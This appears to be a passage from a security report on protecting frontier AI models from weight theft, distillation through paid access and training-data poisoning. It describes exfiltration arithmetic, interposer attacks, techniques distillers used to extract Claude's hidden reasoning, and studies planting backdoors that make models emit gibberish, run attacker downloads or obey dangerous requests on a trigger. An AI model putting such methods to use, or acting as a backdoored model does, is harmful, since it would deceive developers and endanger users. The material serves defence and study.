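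The researchers favoured a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is far fewer than the billion tokens they used to repair a compressed model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the label. A watermark helps only after a theft, and only if the developer can examine the stolen weights, which isn't possible while a thief runs the model in private.

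### Why an egress limit is not enough on its own

An egress limit has to let customers' answers through. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive 240,000 bits of text, or 3 TB a day in total. If a thief could use all of a company-wide limit set to allow that traffic, they could take a 2 TB model in 16 hours. The compressed copy would use about 4% of one day's allowance.

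*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) relies on hardware-enforced limits on outbound data, and it states explicitly that the model must be much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A popular service can meet this condition only by applying the limit to smaller parts of its system. If the developer spreads the same 3 TB of daily output evenly over 50 sites, each site needs to send out 60 GB a day. A thief who could use a tenth of one site's allowance would need about three weeks to take the compressed model. But each site also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the developer more places to guard.

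Business growth loosens the limit again, because doubling the number of customers at a site means doubling its allowance, which halves the minimum theft time. New products can have a larger effect. By Brown and colleagues' figures, a user who also gets one image a day receives 51 times as much data as a text-only user, and one who gets voice as well receives about 1,000 times as much.

One suggestion is to separate the language model from the machines that produce the final images and sound, so that only the language model's output crosses the guarded boundary. The SL5 standard also allows the reverse, with data-heavy systems inside the boundary and as little as possible going out. The choice depends on which systems need to exchange the most data.

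A developer can also compress text before it leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that language compresses very well, while weights are generally harder to shrink. If compression cuts outgoing text to a tenth of its size, the developer can cut the limit on outgoing data to a tenth, and stealing the weights would take ten times as long.

The same paper suggests a stricter design for the most capable models. The guarded model gives only very short answers, measured in bits, to queries from a weaker model outside, and the weaker model writes the text for the customer. At ten bits per request, a billion requests a day would release 1.25 GB, so getting the compressed model out this way would take at least 100 days. Customers would get some of the stronger model's knowledge but mostly the weaker model's writing, which may not be what they are paying for.

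A patient attacker can wait out any of these limits. At 10 GB a day, the compressed model takes 12.5 days to transfer and the full 2 TB takes 200 days, and state groups often stay in a network longer than that. The limit therefore works only together with detection, and compression gives the defender much less time to notice the theft. If the defender has a 10% chance of noticing on any given day, the chance of discovery is 91% for a 23-day transfer but only 14% for one that takes a day and a half.

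Egress limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the data centre or moving the weights over an internal connection to a machine with a looser limit.

### Fewer copies, narrow interfaces and approvals

A stray copy of the weights may sit on a machine with no limit on outbound data. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. A developer can delete these copies, but it has to keep the ones that serve customers. According to rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security is not equally mature.

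A narrow interface lets researchers use a model without opening its files. A researcher might ask the system to run a test and receive only the score. Anthropic planned this kind of tool in October 2024, along with fake weights that would set off an alarm if someone accessed them.

Interfaces that limit access to a model's weights tend to loosen as staff need more from them. A researcher studying how the model works needs to see its internal numbers, and an engineer tracing a fault may want a function that returns whatever is in memory. Anyone who can call that function repeatedly can collect the weights piece by piece. A developer can cap how much data each function returns and move unusual work like this to a small group on isolated machines, though that group will wait longer for results.

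Two-person approval does little against an intruder who takes over the program that serves customers, because that program can already load the weights without anyone's approval. Reviewing every change to the program's code reduces this risk, and Anthropic included such reviews in its 2024 plan.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also defines the "sophisticated insiders" that the company does not promise to stop as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Anyone who can request access therefore appears to fall outside the promise, although needing approval still makes theft harder for them.

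### Encryption at rest and in use

Encrypting stored weights does not stop an intruder who controls a serving machine, because that machine has to decrypt them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even then. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The Intel processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with keys that the host computer's own software never holds. The NVIDIA hardware extends this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) and encrypts the connections between the chips. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), many earlier designs lacked this support and left data in GPU memory readable.

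Before the work starts, the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded. This step, called attestation, lets a remote computer check the signature against the manufacturer's records. The GPU releases its session keys only after the check succeeds. A developer can use the same check to decide whether to send a machine the key that decrypts the weights.

Attestation shows which program started, but the program may still have flaws. If an intruder exploits a flaw from inside the protected machine, memory encryption does not help, because the program works with decrypted weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) treats the virtual machine as a critical part of the system because it holds the sensitive code and data and has full rights to configure the GPU. The paper also lists the GPU hardware and the connections between chips among the places an attacker could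 target.

Someone with physical access to the machine can also monitor the connection between its processor and memory. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes an attack of this kind, called Membuster. The memory contents were encrypted, but researchers could see which addresses the program used, and from these they worked out which words someone had looked up in a protected dictionary. This kind of leak is more dangerous for a customer's questions than for weights, because knowing where a weight is stored does not reveal its value.

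More recent attacks targeted the protection itself by putting a device called an interposer between the processor and memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites WireTap, a 2025 attack of this kind that broke SGX, an older Intel technology, on servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites two more, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, and Battering RAM used low-cost equipment.

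An intruder who comes in over the network cannot install such a device, so confidential computing remains useful against remote attackers. It is weaker against a data-centre technician or a state that intercepts servers on their way to the customer, even though customers often buy it because they don't trust the people who run the machines. An attestation report does not show who has opened the case, so a developer still needs locked rooms, cameras and inspections of new hardware. In October 2026, Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, because it is building more data centres of its own.

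### Checking answers against the model

If a thief hides weights in a model's answers, those answers differ from what the model would otherwise have produced. A defender can look for the difference by running the same question through the same model on a separate, trusted machine. The comparison has to allow for some mismatches, because small rounding differences between machines can occasionally change a word.

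Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, treat theft as a game between an attacker who controls the serving machine and a defender who checks its answers. They worked out which differences in those answers are legitimate and developed two ways to estimate how likely they are. They argue that checking provably limits how much an attacker can hide, given stated assumptions about which parts of the system the defender can trust. They tested the method on open models of 3 to 30 billion weights and report strong protection at little extra cost. The largest had about 3% as many weights as a trillion-weight model, so the cost and the amount of legitimate variation could differ at that scale.

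In Brown and colleagues' formula, checking reduces s, the share of output that can carry stolen data. If s fell from a tenth to a thousandth, the compressed text-only theft would take about 51 years instead of 188 days. Checking helps however much the attacker compresses the weights, and unlike a tighter egress limit, it does not make honest customers wait.

The defender can check just a sample of answers, because a thief needs to alter a great many of them. But if a service checks a million answers a day and wrongly flags only one in 10,000, its staff still get 100 false alarms every day. They need to combine weak evidence over time without eventually accusing an honest server by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies statistical methods designed for this, which keep the overall risk of a false alarm below a set limit however often someone looks at the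 results.

The trusted machine also needs the weights, so checking adds another copy to guard. The check covers only the model's answers, so an intruder who gets the weights out by another route avoids it.

In its October roadmap update, Anthropic reports a working prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic so that receiving systems can detect changes made in transit. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic says the aim is confidence in the integrity of its outputs, which is broader than stopping theft. It has not published a figure for how much hidden data the prototype would let through.

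### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists ten weight-security controls, six of them with redacted caveats. All ten also appear in the February report, which describes what each does. The last column of the table below relates them to the 2 TB model and its compressed 125 GB copy.

| Control | What it does | Effect on a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Cap the rate at which data leaves sensitive environments | Set the transfer time directly, from 4.4 hours to 23 days in the 2 TB example |
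| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Fewer people can start a copy alone; no effect on its speed |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets employee devices run only approved software | Fewer break-ins through laptops; no effect on an intruder already on a serving machine |
| Hardware security keys | Block logins through fake pages | Fewer stolen accounts; no effect on speed |
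| Device authorisation | Admits only approved company devices to systems with weights | A stolen password is not enough to start a copy |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block writing weights to storage outside the company's control | Close a fast way round the egress limit; at 10 gigabits a second, 2 TB moves in 27 minutes |
| Hourly re-authentication | Ends privileged cloud sessions unless the user logs in again | An hour moves 3% of the compressed copy at 1 megabyte a second, but all of it at 1 gigabit a second |
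| Network segmentation | Separates systems of different sensitivity | More steps before the transfer, and fewer fast connections within reach |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and searches them for unusual activity | Raises the daily chance of detection, which matters most in a slow transfer |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations | The thief has to work from inside, where the egress limit applies |

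Only the first control, the egress limit, sets the speed of a transfer. Most of the others reduce the chance that a transfer starts or keep the thief from bypassing the limit. A weak egress limit would also make hourly re-authentication and monitoring less effective.

The redactions matter more for some controls than for others. A hidden caveat about a few laptops without allowlisting might change little, but a hidden exception to the egress limit for one busy site could shorten a theft from weeks to hours. The published description also doesn't give the limit's rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would delay a theft. Anthropic claims only that the limit makes theft slower and easier to detect.

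Neither confidential computing nor output checking is among the ten. Anthropic has also explored isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It used the prototypes mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and did not build physical security to match. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could serve customers at all under SL5 protection. An isolated serving system still has to send out its answers, so it would also need an egress limit.

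## Detecting and limiting copying through paid access

A developer that sells its model's answers to anyone with an account can lose part of the value of its weights even if every copy stays inside the data centre. A rival can buy those answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The developer then has to identify the rival among its paying customers.

### How distillation works

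The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the method to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. In the original version, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Commercial language models mostly return only text, so a company that distils one uses the text as training data:

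1. It collects tasks in an area where the student is weak, such as repairing faulty code.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers. This is easiest in programming and mathematics, where software can check the result.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer token by token. For a question x and an answer y₁, y₂, ..., training reduces the sum of −log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁), where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token.
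5. It tests the student, finds the remaining weaknesses and starts again.

The teacher can also grade answers, and those grades can steer a student's training by trial and error. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

Even a small collection of one model's answers can be useful for training another. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

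### What a rival gets, compared with stolen weights

Toner told the Senate that nobody can steal a whole model by distillation. A rival can use distillation to speed up or skip some phases of training, but it still needs a base model, engineers and processors.

A rival can buy the answers cheaply. If an exchange contains 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $20 (both figures are illustrative), 16 million exchanges cost $640,000. That is under 1% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, though the rival also has to pay to train the student model on them.

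A distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it was trained to copy. Anthropic reports from its own research that such a model can help users work towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges collected for training barely cover those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible.

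| | Distillation through paid access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the rival | Fees for the answers, plus most of the cost of building a student | A break-in, then only the cost of running the model |
| Completeness | Selected skills, usually at a lower level than the teacher's | The whole model, which the thief can also modify |
| Safeguards | Only those the student's owner adds | Refusals learned in training remain until the thief removes them; outside filters stay behind |
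| What the developer can see | The requests, but often not who is behind them | Possibly nothing |
| What the developer can do on discovery | Ban accounts and make later answers less useful | Very little, because the thief keeps a working copy |

### What queries can recover exactly

Besides training a student model to imitate a commercial model, attackers can use queries to recover some of its actual weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed this in 2024 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

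The last layer computes a score for each token by multiplying the internal state, a list of d numbers, by a matrix W with one row per token. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns of W. Someone who collects more than d complete lists can therefore find d by counting the independent directions they span, and those directions give W up to a change of coordinates.

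The researchers recovered this layer from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. The services did not return complete lists of scores, but the researchers could reconstruct the lists using options the services offered. OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards.

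In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 16,000, the last layer would hold 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3% of the total. The method did not recover the layers beneath it. Even so, developers should withhold numerical detail that few customers need.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 three American developers complained about distillation. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic made the largest claim, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese companies MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

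The White House addressed the matter on 23 April in the memo by Michael Kratsios. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model can do well on common tests and still be weaker elsewhere.

In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns. It gave these figures for five of them:

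| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one pool; over 3,500 in use at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
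| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but Claude wrote the answers, and the companies kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of an individual, and requests relayed by DeepSeek contained working passwords for a Russian government database. If the account is right, distillation also exposed customers' secrets to a foreign company they had not chosen to deal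 with.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint advisory AA26-251A (WaterISAC, *Joint Advisory*, 2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Three weeks later OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

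The accused are companies, and nobody has published evidence that an intelligence service ran the campaigns. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies said the companies "likely" acted with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop reports that the agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

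The accused companies have said little. The three accused in February had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba, accused in June, had not responded by the deadline for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The expert quoted in the article, Tian Feng, called the charge an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian had once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

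Chinese officials said more in private meetings in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but committed to nothing specific. This account comes from an unnamed American official in a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

Nearly all the numbers come from the accusers. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls that limit their supply of chips, and only Anthropic has the account records behind its attributions. But OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations about the use of their own services, and Anthropic says that industry partners corroborated some of its February findings. The broad claim of large-scale, disguised collection is therefore well supported, though outsiders can't check the individual totals.

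### Why limits on each account catch little

Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. A programmer using an AI agent on a large project can make that many requests in a few days, so a limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop legitimate customers.

Some of the later operations used each account much more heavily. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts would have averaged about 860 each. A cap of 100 a day would have forced the operators to use nearly 30,000 accounts for the same volume. That would have required more money and effort, but Anthropic says one proxy network, a service that resells access and hides the real user, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The cap would not have affected Moonshot's relay, in which 5,380 accounts each made fewer than six requests a day.

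A distiller may need far fewer exchanges than this. Anthropic's August Risk Report, as cited by rud.is, defines a successful attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and measurably improves a model on high-risk tasks. If each exchange counts as one transcript, 15 average accounts from the February campaigns would have collected that many. Even if the developer had blocked 99.9% of the 24,000 accounts at the start, the remaining 24 could have collected 16,000 exchanges. A developer can hope to make distillation smaller, slower and more expensive, but is unlikely to prevent it altogether.

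### Linking accounts and checking identities

Single accounts look ordinary, so a developer has to find groups of accounts that belong together. Anthropic describes the clues it used in February. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Some of Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

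The content of the requests can also expose a group. An instruction to act as an expert data analyst is not suspicious on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

Relayed customer conversations are harder to recognise because real people wrote the questions for ordinary reasons, so the developer has to rely more on how the requests arrive than on what they contain. If a company buys old transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, it never appears among the developer's customers, so the developer can only pursue the reseller.

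Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can close the whole group together. When it banned the first pool of accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly moved to a second. But waiting to map the entire network would let the operators collect more model outputs, so a developer has to choose between a fast, partial ban and a later, more complete one.

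Detection errors also harm honest customers. Suppose a service has 5 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest accounts. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 24,880 honest ones. Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity and interfere with normal business.

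An identity check is a milder response than a ban, because most honest customers can pass it. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February it also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had used most. But a stolen access key lets an attacker use an account whose owner has already passed. A shell company may also pass, unless the developer finds out who owns it.

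Developers can detect more copying by sharing what they find. According to Anthropic, some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a network address or payment method that one developer reports may help others find several campaigns. Sharing is especially useful because distillers change targets. After Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its staff thought were less protected.

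Kratsios's memo promised to tell American developers about foreign copying attempts, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. That is probably right, but information about shared proxy networks could still help developers.

### Making answers less useful for training

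A developer can also limit how much distillers learn, on the assumption that some will get through. The most valuable material is the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, because a student model trained on those steps can imitate them instead of having to work out the method from the answers alone.

Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which has been the default since Claude Opus 4, according to rud.is. A newer defence covers the notes Claude writes between tool calls, when it is working as an agent, to explain what it will do next. A smaller model rewrites any note of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. Customers can still follow the work, but the transcript contains less of the original thinking.

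To measure the effect of the defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its live service. Models trained on transcripts produced with the defences on gained clearly less in agentic coding and cyber tests, while the results in biology were mixed. The account by rud.is doesn't include the sizes of these effects. According to that account, the defences applied only to Fable 5 at the time, which presumably refers to the paraphrasing, since the summaries are older. A fault weakened the paraphrasing on one part of the service for a few days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

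Such attempts have already succeeded. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning, according to Anthropic. Most failed, but the company built a larger campaign from those that worked. Claude also returns a reference to its reasoning so that a conversation can continue later. Moonshot and DeepSeek replayed these references in new sessions to recover the text of the reasoning.

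Another common technique was to edit the earlier part of a conversation. In response, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. On some newer models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes it harder for distillers to move their collection to a new account after a ban.

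The rule also burdens honest developers, who may have to rewrite the many programs that shorten old messages or change the available tools partway through a task. They can drop the reasoning instead, but the model may then use many more tokens. Anthropic exempted existing customers at first. On Fable 5.1 and three other models, the rule covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, which probably makes older accounts more valuable to distillers. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts.

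In October, researchers at Xint reported a related flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. A developer that hides its model's reasoning has to protect it in every feature that stores, shortens or transfers a conversation.

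The benefit of rewriting text is uncertain. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested several defences that alter a model's output and found most of them, including paraphrasing, surprisingly ineffective even against unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic's better results may be compatible with this finding, because Anthropic shortens the text and so removes information, whereas an ordinary paraphrase keeps most of it. But all such defences are limited, because a developer has to deliver working code to a customer who asks for it, and a student model can learn from that code.

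Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for researchers and customers to check how the model reached its answer. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, which early research had relied on, probably because it feared distillation.

### How much distillation matters

Distillation is a normal part of AI development. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, as Toner notes, and academics often distil commercial models in their research. The American companies object to competitors doing it against their terms of service, usually through false accounts. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, and using fake identities and stolen cards may be a crime, but NDTV reports that distillation itself is not illegal. CyberScoop adds that American developers face lawsuits over their own use of copyrighted work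 for training, which makes their complaint less sympathetic but does not refute it.

The main dispute is how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from training on American models' answers. In the September advisory, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that public information did not settle the matter, and that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow so closely. She thought their own inventions and other ways of acquiring secrets also mattered. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and model designs, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

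Larger numbers have come out since Toner spoke, but they reflect how hard the companies tried more than how much they gained. At 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens, or 1.5% of an illustrative training set of 20 trillion. That percentage could understate the benefit, because a little well-chosen reasoning late in training can matter more than a great deal of ordinary web text. It could also overstate the benefit, because much of what a distiller collects may be useless. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the harvested answers. Anthropic's tests on base models come closest to this, but they show only that its transcripts can improve a model, not how much they improved Qwen or Kimi.

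On this evidence, Toner's advice to favour measures that also help against other threats is sensible. Linking fraudulent accounts will catch criminals and resellers as well as distillers, while rewritten notes help against little besides distillation. Anthropic's position also supports her warning about neglecting other threats. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic expects that closing the routes through paid access will make stealing the weights more attractive. A developer that makes distillation difficult but guards its weights poorly may push a determined rival towards stealing them, which would do more damage.

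## Keeping manipulated data out of training

An attacker can change a developer's model by adding or editing examples in its training data so that the model learns something the developer did not intend. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Unlike theft and distillation, it alters the developer's own model. An outsider can publish bad examples on the web and hope that the developer collects them, while an intruder inside the developer's systems can edit the stored dataset after the developer has checked it. Both can do the same damage to the model, but most defences work mainly against one or the other.

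### How poisoned examples change a model

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. It does the same with poisoned documents, so if a few hundred contain the same odd string followed by gibberish, each one makes the model slightly more likely to produce gibberish after that string.

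A backdoor's trigger string almost never occurs in ordinary text, so training on that text does little to weaken the backdoor. This is probably why a backdoor can survive among billions of clean documents. An opinion about a well-known company is harder to plant, because many other pages mention the company and influence what the model learns about it.

Poisoning can also help attackers learn what data a model was trained on. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how one attacker can use poison to make a model memorise more of its training data, which helps a second attacker work out which records were in the training data.

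### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs that halved or doubled the clean text for the two smallest sizes.

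The attack aimed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035% of those used to train the smallest. The results were much the same for both models, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times as high for the smallest.

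Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

It is unclear whether the experiment's result holds for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. One brief search found no published pretraining test above that size. Both backdoor behaviours were simple, and the researchers did not check whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

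### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the 13-billion-weight model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of average length. In an illustrative training set of 20 trillion tokens, the same share would be about 12 million documents. If 250 documents were enough there too, which nobody has shown, the attacker would need no more documents than for the smaller set, but the developer would have 77 times as much text to check. The larger set would also give the attacker more places to plant them.

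This makes dilution a doubtful defence. The NSA's guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. But in the 250-document experiment, more than 20 times as much clean data made no clear difference.

The number of documents also determines how good a filter has to be. If an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into a collection, a filter that removes 97% of them leaves 300, which was enough in the experiment. A filter that removes 99% leaves 100, which was too few.

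General damage to a model behaves differently from a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of the training data, ε, grew. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly followed C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. At a share of 0.00016%, the damage should be far too small to notice, so a developer cannot rely on a drop in overall quality to reveal a backdoor.

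### Whether harmful behaviour is as easy to plant

A state is unlikely to want a model that merely writes gibberish after a secret phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to carry out a complex plan for stealing data.

Other experiments have planted more dangerous behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned data trained the models to respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, and the other was a kind of ordinary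 text that the victim's own files might contain. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With 32 tries allowed, a figure of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of only about 8% per try. But a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

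The attack needed many more poisoned documents than the gibberish experiment. At 0.1%, the training set held roughly 500,000 of them. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the success rate with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single series of runs. Even 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents that produced gibberish. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so it is unclear whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents made the difference.

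A more elaborate goal may also be harder for the attacker to achieve. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for a later training stage, reports that success fell steadily as the text the attacker wanted the model to produce grew longer.

The objection holds against the number 250, but poisoning can still produce harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

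Later training removes some poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, without using a trigger. In a model of 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Larger models kept less of the effect, unlike in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where they kept more. The trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment may explain the difference, because clean training covers ordinary questions and seldom includes the trigger. The wording of the poison also matters, since the 92.7% in Hu and colleagues' test fell to 3.2% with another style of poisoned text.

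### Ratings, rewards and text written by other models

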